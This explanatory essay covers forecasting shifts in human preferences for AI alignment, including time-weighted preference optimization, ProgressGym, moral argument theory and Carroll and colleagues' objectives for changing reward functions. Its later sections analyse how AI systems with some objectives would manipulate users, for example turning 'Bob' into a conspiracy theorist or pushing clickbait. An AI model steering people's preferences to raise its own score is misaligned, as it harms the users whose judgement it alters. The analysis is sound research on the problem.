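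Adjusting the learning rate doesn't help with newcomers, who have no earlier answers to revise. The system could assume that they want what existing residents of the same age and occupation want, and update its totals from the town's population records. That assumption might fail in the example, because people who moved to the town partly for its night life would support night buses more than their age and occupation suggest. Giving newcomers the original survey when they arrive would measure the difference without asking anybody twice.

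## Forecasting how preferences will change

Repeat surveys and newcomers' answers can update an estimate, but a ten-year timetable also needs estimates for future years. For those years, the system has to assume something about how preferences will change. The cautious assumption is that they won't. Bolder assumptions are that past trends will continue or that some known cause will keep pushing opinion in one direction. A bolder assumption allows a more specific forecast but adds another way for it to be wrong.

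### Keeping the last measurement

Persistence is forecasters' term for using the latest result as the forecast. Over a couple of weeks it is very hard to beat, which is why a twelve-day-old poll was worth 286 respondents in an earlier section. The town needs to know how fast that advantage shrinks.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson tested persistence, the forecast that opinion will stay the same, on 63 moral questions from the General Social Survey. They used the results from 2010, 2012, 2014 and 2016 as forecasts for 2018 and averaged the squared errors for each year. The square roots of those averages give typical errors of 2.9 percentage points for forecasts two years ahead, 4.8 for four years, and 6.7 for both six and eight.

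If opinion on buses changed at that speed, a 60–40 majority would probably still be a majority after eight years, while a 52–48 majority could flip within two. So a forecast matters most where the town is closely divided, and a small error there is most likely to predict the wrong majority. Bus preferences may well change faster than moral opinions, since the 24-point fall in the town's support for the late bus would be extreme among the changes on these 63 questions.

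Persistence can still allow for cohort replacement, if the system holds each group's preferences fixed and updates only the size of each group.

### Giving old answers less weight

Developers often train on comparisons collected over several years, and an ordinary reward model treats them all as equally current. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction called non-stationary direct preference optimization.

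Direct preference optimization is a way to train a language model on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The language model itself supplies the scores. An answer's score depends on how much more likely training has made that answer:

score = τ × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The developer chooses τ, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. Suppose τ is 1, and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The gap in scores is then ln 2 − ln 0.5, or about 1.39, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to an 80% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the language model until such predictions match the recorded choices.

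Son and colleagues make two changes. They use a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, in which every score also depends on the date, so the same pair of answers can have a gap of 0.8 in one year and −0.2 in another. They then estimate the scores for the present only, and multiply the penalty for each recorded choice by

γ^k

where k is the number of time steps between that choice and the newest data, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a choice from 14 steps back counts about half as much as a new one, and a choice from 90 steps back counts about 1%.

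Suppose the town had run three surveys of equal size, two years apart, and support for the late bus was 50%, then 54%, then 60%. A model that ignores the dates would estimate support at the average, about 55%. If each survey counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate rises to 57%. However small γ is, the estimate can't go above 60%, because a weighted average never leaves the range of its data. The method therefore reduces the effect of outdated answers but can't project the upward trend into the future.

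The developer also has to choose γ. Son and colleagues make no assumption about the direction or timing of the drift. They assume only that its total size, added up over all T time steps, stays below a known limit B. Their proof then uses

γ = 1 − √(B / dT)

where d is the number of quantities that describe the preferences. With d = 8, T = 100 and B = 2, γ is 0.95. If preferences could drift four times as far, γ would fall to 0.90, so the model would forget old data about twice as fast.

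The proof also gives an upper limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best possible one. If preferences never change, the limit for standard methods shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as much data. With drift, the limit in this proof shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root, so halving it takes sixteen times as much.

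Son and colleagues simulated the drift in their experiments. In one, the recorded preferences moved gradually over 100 time steps from typical American answers on global issues to typical German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. A Llama 2 model trained with the new weights correctly predicted more than 60% of the final preferences, against about 55% with ordinary training. In another, they labelled the early data with one reward model and the later data with a different one. The new method's lead reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences. When preferences didn't change, the two methods did equally well. Writing the date into each prompt made no meaningful difference.

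These results show that the weighting works when the developer has a reasonable idea of the drift. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the time step at which they made the preferences change. A town wouldn't know that date, and the limit B is roughly what it is trying to find out. With only one survey, the weights have no effect because every answer has the same date. The method would be more useful for the ticket records, since new ones keep arriving.

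### Extending a trend

To forecast support above 60%, the system has to assume that support will keep rising. A straight line through the last two surveys adds another 6 points and gives 66%. A quadratic, the simplest curve through all three surveys, also continues the acceleration. Support rose by 4 points and then by 6, so the quadratic adds 8 and gives 68%.

The table compares these forecasts. The last column gives the typical error that sampling alone would cause in the next forecast if each survey asked 1,000 people.

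| Method | Next survey | Four surveys ahead | Error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, halving each time | 57% | 57% | 1.0 points |
| Persistence | 60% | 60% | 1.5 points |
| Line through the last two | 66% | 84% | 3.5 points |
| Quadratic through all three | 68% | 104% | 6.8 points |

The quadratic passes 100% at the fourth step. Forecasters can avoid this by extrapolating the log odds, ln(share / (1 − share)), instead of the percentage. On that scale, a line through the last two surveys gives 65.7% for the next one and never reaches 100%.

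Changing the scale does not reduce sampling error, which extrapolation magnifies. The line's forecast is twice the latest result minus the one before, so a one-point error in the latest survey becomes two points in the forecast. With the quadratic, it becomes three. The acceleration that the quadratic relies on is also doubtful here, because it is only 2 points, and with surveys of this size, chance alone would typically produce an apparent acceleration or slowdown of nearly 4. Even if the trend is steady, a line through two such surveys is more accurate than persistence on average only when support moves by more than about 3 points between surveys. A longer series would help, because a line fitted to many surveys depends less on any one of them.

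Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried extrapolation over a much longer period in *ProgressGym*. They worried that AI systems trained on present-day preferences would entrench present-day moral mistakes, so they wanted algorithms that could anticipate moral progress. Because they couldn't survey people from past centuries, they trained models to stand in for them. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on each century's writing, using 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, which gave them 18 models for nine centuries. To compare the models' values, they asked each model thousands of questions and summarised its answers as 19 numbers.

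An algorithm goes through the centuries in order. In each one it receives the preferences of that century's stand-in and uses them to train an AI model. Qiu and colleagues set three challenges:

- PG-Follow scores how close the AI model's values are to those of the current century, with a maximum of 8.
- PG-Predict also rewards closeness to later centuries and gives more weight to those further ahead, with a maximum of 45.
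- PG-Coevolve lets the AI model influence people. The researchers train the next stand-in partly on the AI model's answers, then score how far the stand-in has moved towards later values, again out of 45.

The baseline algorithm simply follows, training on the current century's preferences. The extrapolating algorithms first project those preferences one or two centuries ahead. Qiu and colleagues ran both with direct preference optimization and with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a reward model first. These are the best scores on PG-Predict:

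| Training method | Following | First-order extrapolation | Second-order extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | 23.3 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Direct preference optimization | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |

Extrapolation helped with only one of the two training methods, and following got the best score overall. The gain in the first row may have little to do with foresight, because with a reward model, second-order extrapolation also beat following on PG-Follow, a challenge that gives no credit for looking ahead, by 6.8 to 4.3. Qiu and colleagues suggest that extrapolation made training more stable. On PG-Coevolve, extrapolation scored 39.0 against 36.7 with direct preference optimization, but with a reward model it broke the AI model's ability to follow instructions. The researchers call all these results exploratory.

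It isn't clear what "order" means in these experiments. In the paper's main equation, taking differences M times gives zero. M = 1 then means no change, which would make first-order extrapolation identical to following, and M = 2 means a straight line. A theorem in the appendix instead describes a straight line for M = 1 and a quadratic for M = 2. The paper elsewhere treats following as order zero, which fits the theorem better.

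The algorithm also has trouble extrapolating choices between two answers. It records a choice of answer A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. If one century's stand-in chose A and the next chose B, a line runs from +1 through −1 to −3, so the algorithm puts B's win into the training data three times. If both chose A, the line stays at +1. A straight line can therefore exaggerate a change that has already happened, but it never predicts a new one. A quadratic can predict a change, but only a return to an earlier choice. For example, if the stand-ins chose A, then B, then B again, it forecasts A. Percentages would avoid this problem, because a rise from 40% to 48% can be extrapolated to a majority that doesn't exist yet.

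The stand-ins are the weakest part of the experiment. Qiu and colleagues report that their models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that the models for different centuries came out nearly alike on some moral questions. They trained a second set to try to improve this. The texts are mostly English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century, so some apparent changes in values may be changes in what kind of writing survived. Llama 3 was also trained on a great deal of modern text before it was trained on any medieval text. When asked about God and the king, the thirteenth-century model gave an answer that sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval subject: "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God".

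### A theory of why opinions change

A trend line uses only the past results for one question. If forecasters understood what changes opinion, they could predict opinion on questions with no past results, and could tell a lasting trend from survey results that moved in the same direction by chance. The best-tested attempt to explain these changes is moral argument theory, which Strimling, Eriksson and their colleagues developed from research on the kinds of reasons people give for moral judgements.

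According to the theory, almost everyone is open to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity persuade mainly moral conservatives. People occasionally change their minds when they hear an argument of a kind that matters to them. An opinion with more of the widely accepted arguments on its side should therefore gain support over time, and the larger its argument advantage, the faster it should gain.

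Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, model mathematically how moral opinions spread. People meet at random and hear arguments for each other's opinions. Conservatives are equally likely to switch in either direction. Liberals switch to the advantaged opinion at the same rate as conservatives, but switch away from it less often, by a fraction a. Suppose half the population is liberal, each opinion has 50% support in both groups, a is 0.4, and a person who hears an argument for the opposite opinion would normally switch 10% of the time. If everybody hears one argument per step, 2.5% of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion in the first step and 1.5% switch away, so liberal support for it rises to 51%. Conservative support stays at 50%. In the next step, conservatives hear arguments for the advantaged opinion slightly more often, so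 their support for it starts to rise too.

Researchers measure argument advantage by asking people which arguments could support each opinion, without trying to persuade them. Participants in the 2022 study first answered a moral question, such as whether they favoured the death penalty. From a list of general arguments, they then ticked those that could support their own opinion and those that its opponents might use. For each argument about harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers subtracted the share of participants who ticked it for one opinion from the share who ticked it for the other, then averaged the differences. Supporters and opponents of an opinion gave much the same results.

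Suppose 60% of residents think harm arguments support the late bus, because people might get stranded, and 50% think they support the midday service, because patients need to reach the clinic. For fairness the shares are 30% and 50%, and for liberty 40% and 30%. The differences are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which average to zero, so the theory would not predict which way preferences will shift. Many practical questions are probably like this.

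To turn an advantage into a forecast, Strimling and colleagues use

future log odds = current log odds + (α + β × advantage) × number of time steps

Estimates of α and β come from past trends across many questions. For the forecasts from 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. An opinion with 50% support and an advantage of 0.25 would gain 0.06 in log odds per step and reach 57% after five steps. With the same advantage, an opinion that starts at 90% would reach only 92%, because the same shift in log odds changes the percentage less near the top.

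The theory fits past opinion well. The first large test compared it with 44 years of American polls, covering 74 issues according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*. Opinion moved fast on same-sex marriage, where supporters rely on fairness and opponents on authority and purity, but slowly on euthanasia, where both sides have strong arguments. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trends on 35 policies, so the advantage accounts for a little over 60% of the variation in those trends.

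The 2022 study matters more because forecasting is harder than fitting the past. It first tested how well the theory would have predicted the 2018 survey from earlier starting points. It then registered forecasts for 102 opinions before the next survey's results came out. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, again as square roots of the published averages.

| Forecast | No change | Past trend continues | Argument advantage |
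|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010 for 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| From 2012 for 2018 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| From 2014 for 2018 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| From 2016 for 2018 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| From 2018 for 2021, registered | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| The same, leaving out 14 questions | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The first four rows may make the theory look slightly better than it is. Participants judged the arguments years after 2010, when they could already see which opinions had gained ground, and this could have affected which arguments they ticked. The registered forecasts don't have this problem, and there the theory did no better than extending past trends. It did beat the assumption of no change, which was the main test the researchers had set in advance, but only by about a quarter of a percentage point. On an evenly divided question, the theory's forecast would be about as accurate as a poll of 84 people,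 while reusing the old result would be about as accurate as a poll of 76.

The 2021 survey was an unusually hard test. The pandemic delayed it and moved it from face-to-face interviews to the web, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The period also included the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. When Strimling and colleagues excluded 14 questions connected with those events, the theory correctly predicted the direction of change for 76% of the remaining questions, compared with 61% for past trends. But they chose to exclude these questions after seeing the results, and a forecaster can't know beforehand which questions an event will disrupt.

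In the registered comparison, the model tied with a method that needs no theory. The researchers' own institute, the Institute for Futures Studies, was less careful in *The triumph of secular individualism*, which quotes a claim that the model did "considerably better than all known methods" on the new data.

The 2025 study tested the theory much more widely, on 33 issues in 94 societies. Strimling and colleagues had 965 people in the United States and Greece judge the arguments, and the judgments from the two countries matched almost perfectly. Across the 33 issues, argument advantage correlated with the global change in opinion at 0.63 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.83). Opinion also moved faster in societies where people relied more on harm and fairness than on authority, loyalty and purity, as the theory predicts. Because these changes had already happened, the results support the theory as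 an explanation more than they show that it can forecast.

The most clearly wrong prediction was about equal rights for legal immigrants. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour them, yet support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this was because the number of migrants had grown, which changed the situation people were judging. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* reports an experiment with 375 people that supports the assumption about who responds to which arguments, but several earlier experiments gave conflicting results.

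### Language models and experts as forecasters

A language model doesn't need a long data series or a written theory to forecast opinion. It was trained on text about past changes in opinion and may have learned patterns in them. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) uses the term "value forecasting" for guiding AI systems with such predictions. Ghenis tested the approach on the General Social Survey by giving a model the past results for a question and asking for the percentage in a later year.

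In the first test, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series received results up to 2010 and predicted those for 2024 on 16 questions. Its training data ran to September 2021 and could have covered about eleven of those fourteen years, so this was closer to a three-year forecast than a fourteen-year one. The model's average error was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change, and it got the direction right on 14 of the 15 questions where the figure moved.

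Ghenis also ran a cleaner test with GPT-4o, whose training ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% range from 66% to 72%, but the result was 55%. A forecast of no change since 2021 would have missed by 7 points, half as much as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o also predicted 73% support for legalising marijuana, and the result of 68% was again outside its range. Across 17 questions, the ranges that should have contained 80% of the results contained 59%.

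The prompt made the first forecast harder than necessary by listing results only up to 2021. The 2022 figure, 61%, was already public and suggested that the rise had stalled.

Ghenis suggests that the fall may be noise around a long upward trend, since 2024 was an election year and the survey had moved from interviews to the web. The move to the web is a weak explanation, because by Ghenis's own account the survey ran mainly on the web in both 2022 and 2024, and support dropped by 6 points between those years. Cohort replacement can't explain the fall either, because support fell by 7 to 10 points in every age group, including the youngest, from 2021 to 2024. The long trend may still resume, but no survey could contradict a forecast that counts every rise as the trend and every fall as noise.

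The same figures allow a rough check on moral argument theory, whose published forecasts run to 2030 but don't seem to have been scored against the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty favour acceptance of abortion, premarital sex and homosexuality, so the theory predicts a rise on all three. Between 2018 and 2024, support for abortion for any reason rose from 50% to 60%, and acceptance of premarital sex rose from 62% to 65%, but acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 57% to 55%. In 2021 the theory's forecasts on homosexuality had been among its most accurate, with a typical error of 1.9 points compared with 3.9 for a forecast of no change, so accuracy over the first three years didn't guarantee accuracy over the next three.

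Newer models may forecast better than GPT-4o, but researchers can't use the 2024 survey to find out, because its results are probably in those models' training data. A fair test needs survey results published after the model's training ends, and the further ahead a model forecasts, the longer researchers must wait to check it.

Human experts' forecasts of social change are not a high standard to beat. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues) describes tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted monthly changes in areas such as political preferences, polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical rules or members of the public. The better teams tended to use simple models and base their forecasts on past data.

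Ghenis draws a different lesson from the failed forecast. An AI could predict what people would want under stated conditions, such as greater wealth or more time to deliberate, instead of predicting opinion in a given year. In 2024, 43% of the poorest quarter of respondents accepted same-sex relations, compared with 67% of the richest quarter, so Ghenis thinks rising incomes might shift values in the same direction. Ghenis acknowledges that this gap doesn't show that poor people's views would change if they became rich. Such forecasts are also harder to test, because the conditions may never arise. The next section covers whether even an accurate one should have any authority over present wishes.

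### Reversals, shocks and new questions

When a trend reverses, the methods that extrapolate most make the largest errors. Suppose the town's fourth survey shows 55% support for the late bus, after 50%, 54% and 60%. The weighted average misses by 2 points, persistence by 5, the line by 11 and the quadratic by 13. The bigger problem is how much the next forecast changes. For the fifth survey, persistence forecasts 55% and the line 50%, but the quadratic forecasts 39%, down from 68% for the fourth. A timetable based on the quadratic would change sharply even though residents' preferences had hardly changed.

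Moral argument theory treats each opinion's advantage as constant, so it doesn't predict lasting reversals unless the arguments change. A language model could in principle predict one because its training data includes accounts of earlier backlashes, but in Ghenis's test the model extended the trend.

Shocks are a different problem because the information a forecaster would need doesn't exist yet. In 2021, moral argument theory's largest errors were on free speech for people who advocate military rule, a question the Capitol attack had just made concrete. The typical error there was 12.7 points, compared with 11.3 for assuming no change. Strimling and colleagues argue that shocks matter less over long periods, because their effects fade while arguments keep moving opinion in the same direction. That is plausible for opinions about speech but less so for buses, where a single event, such as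 the hospital moving across town, can permanently change which routes residents need.

The town can still prepare for shocks it can imagine. It could ask in the first survey which timetable residents would want if the hospital moved, and keep the answers in case that happens. Giving recent data more weight also helps after a shock, if new data arrive. A system that no longer surveys people would have to detect the change from ticket sales alone.

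Most of these methods can't predict answers to questions that nobody has asked before. When driverless vans reach the town in year six, there is no last measurement to keep, no old data to discount and no trend to extend. Moral argument theory needs no past data, but its formula starts from current support, which somebody has to measure. Qiu and colleagues consider new concepts a basic difficulty for any method that extrapolates from data, because moral progress seems to depend heavily on them. They suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy, but haven't tested this.

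A language model could at least estimate opinion on the vans from what people elsewhere have said about them. On new survey questions, such estimates were as accurate as surveys of 7 to 49 people, depending on the model. The town could match the best of these estimates by asking 50 residents who had tried the vans.

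## Choosing whose preferences to serve, and from which time

Even if the town's system could forecast every resident's preferences perfectly for all ten years, it would still have to choose which preferences each timetable should satisfy. In the first section, r(x, i, t) is the score that person i gives timetable x at time t. A resident may give the year-eight timetable one score in year one, when answering the survey, another in year eight, when riding the buses, and a third in year ten, when looking back. A perfect forecast would supply all three scores but would not determine which one the system should use.

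Most developers never face this choice explicitly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that the main alignment methods all assume that a single objective can represent human preferences and that its authority never changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop that assumption and ask what an AI should aim for without it.

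### When the judge can change

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of making decisions in sequence, and extend it into what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

- **States** are the situations the world can be in, such as the current timetable and the number of working buses.
- **Actions** are what the AI can do, such as adding a late bus.
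- **Evaluators** are the conditions that the person judging the outcome can be in. An evaluator includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each evaluator has its own reward function.
- **Transitions** are the probabilities of the next state and the next evaluator, given the present ones and the AI's action.

An ordinary decision process has only one reward function, and its transitions change only the state of the world. When preferences can change, an action can also change how people judge outcomes. For example, running buses late into the evening for a year uses up drivers' hours, and it may also lead some residents to take evening jobs and then rate the late bus higher.

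Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows all the reward functions and exactly how its actions change the evaluator, so the difficulties they find would remain even if forecasting were perfect. Counting the evaluator as part of the state and writing one reward function that covers both doesn't help either. This approach either lets the present evaluator judge each step, which is only one of several options, or leaves open which evaluator should judge.

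Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each row applies whatever Bob believes at the time. Original Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he later comes to believe it, while converted Bob wants the AI always to show it, even if he stops believing it. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every evaluator the person could become.

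### What counts as doing nothing

To judge whether the AI influenced Bob, Carroll and colleagues compare his preferences with an inaction baseline, the course they would have taken had the AI done nothing. Because that course may involve chance, they define the baseline as a set of probabilities over the evaluators Bob might have at each step. The AI influences him if its policy changes those probabilities. This definition covers accidental side effects as well as changes the AI was trying to bring about.

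Inaction is easy to define for Bob but not for a bus timetable. If the town's AI did nothing, last year's timetable might continue, a council planner might draw up a new one, or the buses might stop. Suppose the AI keeps the late bus running and residents come to depend on it. The AI has changed nothing if inaction means that last year's timetable continues, but if it means that a planner cuts the late bus, the AI has influenced everyone who now depends on that bus.

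Carroll and colleagues face the same problem in an example where a recommender can show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A town would have to choose its baseline before it could measure the AI's influence, and the choice would affect the result.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could have when preferences change. The table shows each objective applied to Bob over three steps, starting from his original views.

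| Objective | What the AI aims for | Three steps of conspiracy theories | Three steps of inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest total, with each step scored by the person as they are at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Final | Highest total, with every step scored by the person as they are at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Initial | Highest total, with every step scored by the person as they were at the start | −300 | 30 |
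| Natural shifts | Highest total, with each step scored by the person they would have been under inaction, averaged over the possibilities | −300 | 30 |
| Constrained real-time | Highest real-time total among policies that leave the person's development as it would have been under inaction | Ruled out | 30 |
| Myopic | Highest score for the next step alone, from the person as they are now | −100 for the first step | 10 for the first step |
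| Privileged | Highest total, with every step scored by one evaluator the designer has chosen | −300 from original Bob, 300 from converted Bob | 30 from original Bob, −300 from converted Bob |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | A policy that every evaluator rates at least as high as inaction, and that can't be improved for one of them without making it worse for another | Ruled out | Allowed |

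The real-time objective is attractive because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to pursuing this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at the time. But with enough steps, the objective makes converting Bob worthwhile. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and inaction scores 20. From the third step on, converted Bob's approval outweighs the original objection by a growing margin.

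The argument that Bob is better off converted if the numbers are right assumes that his two selves' scores are on the same scale and can be added. Original Bob might raise his objection to −1,000 to prevent the conversion, but converted Bob could then raise his approval too, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much this assumption matters. A person initially scores the AI doing nothing at 5 and the AI influencing them at 0. After being influenced, they score these at 25 and 20. Doing nothing for two steps scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing the person and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. An AI with the real-time objective would therefore influence the person, even though they prefer inaction both before and after.

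The argument for the final objective is that people can often judge an experience better after having it. But the AI can change the preferences by which it is judged. Converting Bob wins by 100 to 10 even over a single step, because Bob gives the score after the AI has converted him. Training a chatbot on human ratings is similar in one respect, because raters score an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

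The initial objective seems to solve this problem, because later changes in Bob's views don't increase the AI's reward. A town that surveys its residents once and serves those answers for ten years has the same objective. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he drifts back to his original views. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because by then Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

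Even without this kind of lock-in, serving people's initial preferences can change them. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and score each step of that life at −10. An AI with the initial objective would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because it would judge that life by his original preferences, which rate it highly. Changing what Derek wants isn't part of the AI's objective, but it would be an unavoidable effect of making him a poet. Carroll and colleagues point out that the later Derek's misery could be made arbitrarily large without affecting the AI's choice.

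An AI with the final objective keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, apparently so that he becomes ambitious again and looks back on the poetry with approval. Under the real-time objective, which did so badly for Bob, the AI leaves Derek alone.

Two of the objectives rely on the inaction baseline. The natural-shifts objective takes into account how people would have changed without the AI, so it doesn't hold them to their first answers, and the AI can't raise its score by changing the preferences it is scored against. But without the AI, Derek would have remained ambitious and written no poetry, and the scores he would then have given still favour pushing him into poetry. The constrained objective would forbid this because it allows no influence on preferences at all, but in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, that leaves inaction as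 the only policy. A tutoring system couldn't teach anyone to enjoy mathematics, and a town could hardly move a bus stop, since any lasting change in the service probably affects where somebody works and what they later want.

A myopic AI looks only one step ahead, so it has no reason to change people for a later reward, but it can still change them by accident. A myopic recommender shows clickbait because it gets more clicks than news at first, even though it later leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. A myopic AI would also push Derek into poetry, because ambitious Derek already approves of the first step.

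It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site picks each video by the predicted length of the whole session, then retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simple conditions, this process arrives at the same policy as planning the entire session. A timetable system that scored each year's service by how many people were still buying season tickets five years later would likewise have a hidden long-term aim.

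The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right evaluator, but someone has to justify the choice. Even a good choice can lead the AI to turn the person into somebody else. For example, if the designer decides that ambitious Derek is the real one, the AI will still make him an unhappy poet.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves, because some influence is welcome. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck would be worst, so the AI may argue for either career. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. His test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had suggested that a nudge is legitimate if people afterwards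 judge that it made them better off, but Pettigrew objected that manipulation can also produce that judgement.

The drawback is that any self the person could become can veto an action. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories just once in three steps, original Bob's total falls from 30 to −80, so the AI must do nothing. The rule would be even stricter for a whole town, since almost any new timetable is worse for some version of some resident. The cautious rules in an earlier section at least let the town ignore a small percentage of the losses.

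### Why the numbers can't settle it

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she feels energised, scores nudges at +100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

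Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone but might approve of nudging Diana. The scores and transitions are identical in the two cases, so no objective that uses only them can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could in principle include whatever makes the difference, such as whether the AI misled the person, but they doubt that anyone could include every such fact, or get people to express it as a score.

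This resembles the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found in inferring preferences from behaviour, where researchers couldn't tell from the data which actions were mistakes. Here, even a designer with complete knowledge of the preferences can't tell from them which changes are legitimate. The designer has to make that judgement in both cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the options are to be very cautious and risk doing nothing useful, or to take a position on which influences are acceptable. They remain hopeful because people help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

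### Past, present and future selves

Philosophers discussed changing preferences long before AI researchers did. Carroll and colleagues adapted the reluctant poet from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared two views of how a person should decide. On the self-interest theory, people should do what will be best for them over their whole lives. On one version of the present-aim theory, they should do what best serves their current aims, giving no special weight to aims they will have later.

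Past desires are a problem for anyone who wants to count all of a person's desires equally. Suppose a young person wants to be a poet, and wants this even if the desire later fades. If it has faded by middle age, few people would say it still gives the person a reason to write poetry. But if a desire stops counting once the person no longer has it, one can ask why a desire should count before the person has it. One answer is that the future self, unlike the past self, will have to live with the result.

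That answer suits the bus timetable fairly well. The resident of year eight has to wait for the bus, so the resident of year one has a weak claim to decide when it comes. It works less well for wishes that aren't about the resident's own convenience. Somebody who voted in year one to keep a stop outside the school may have wanted it for the children who would use it later, and that reason still holds after the voter loses interest in buses.

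In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the scores of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose a resident has to vote in year five on a contract that would guarantee the late bus for five years but reduce the midday service. A positive score counts in favour of the contract.

| Self | Score | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | +6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
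| Present | +2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Future | −5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | −0.4 | +0.7 |

The resident should vote against the contract with weights A and for it with weights B. Moving a tenth of the weight from the future to the past reverses the decision, although the scores are the same. A better forecast could make the −5 more accurate, but it couldn't determine which weights the resident should use.

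Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a significant advance but raise two difficulties. If the person chooses new weights at each decision, the resulting plans may be inconsistent. A resident might accept the contract one year and spend the next trying to cancel it. The weights are also hard to separate from the scores. Original Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of becoming a happy conspiracy theorist. If so, giving converted Bob a low weight counts that opinion twice.

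A further problem with an AI system is that somebody has to choose how much weight it gives to residents' preferences from different times. If the town asks residents to choose their own weights, their present preferences determine how much their earlier and later ones count. If the developer chooses, residents may never learn that anyone made the choice.

### What people would want if they knew more

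In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a different standard, called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. This is a form of the privileged objective, with an improved version of humanity as the chosen evaluator.

Predicting what people would want under these conditions differs from predicting what they will want. Suppose a false rumour spreads in year nine that the late bus is bankrupting the town, and support for it collapses. A perfect forecast would include the collapse, but an extrapolation would leave it out because better-informed residents wouldn't believe the rumour. An extrapolation would also show support that never appears in any poll if residents would support a route change once they understood the traffic figures but will never look at them.

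Ghenis's idea of predicting what people would want if they were richer is similar. Such a prediction should carry authority only if the imagined conditions would improve people's judgement. Learning that a rumour is false probably does, but becoming richer may just give someone different interests.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that every attempt to correct preferences in this way depends on values from outside those preferences. An economist who sets aside choices made under addiction, for example, has already decided that addiction distorts what people want. Yudkowsky's proposal takes these values partly from people's own ideals, since it refers to the people they wish they were, but those are their current ideals, and ideals change too.

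In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that correcting for missing information can help when preferences change because people learn. They doubt that it helps when people take up a new way of life, or come to accept poor conditions because nothing better is available. In those cases, the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones, so more information doesn't settle which to follow.

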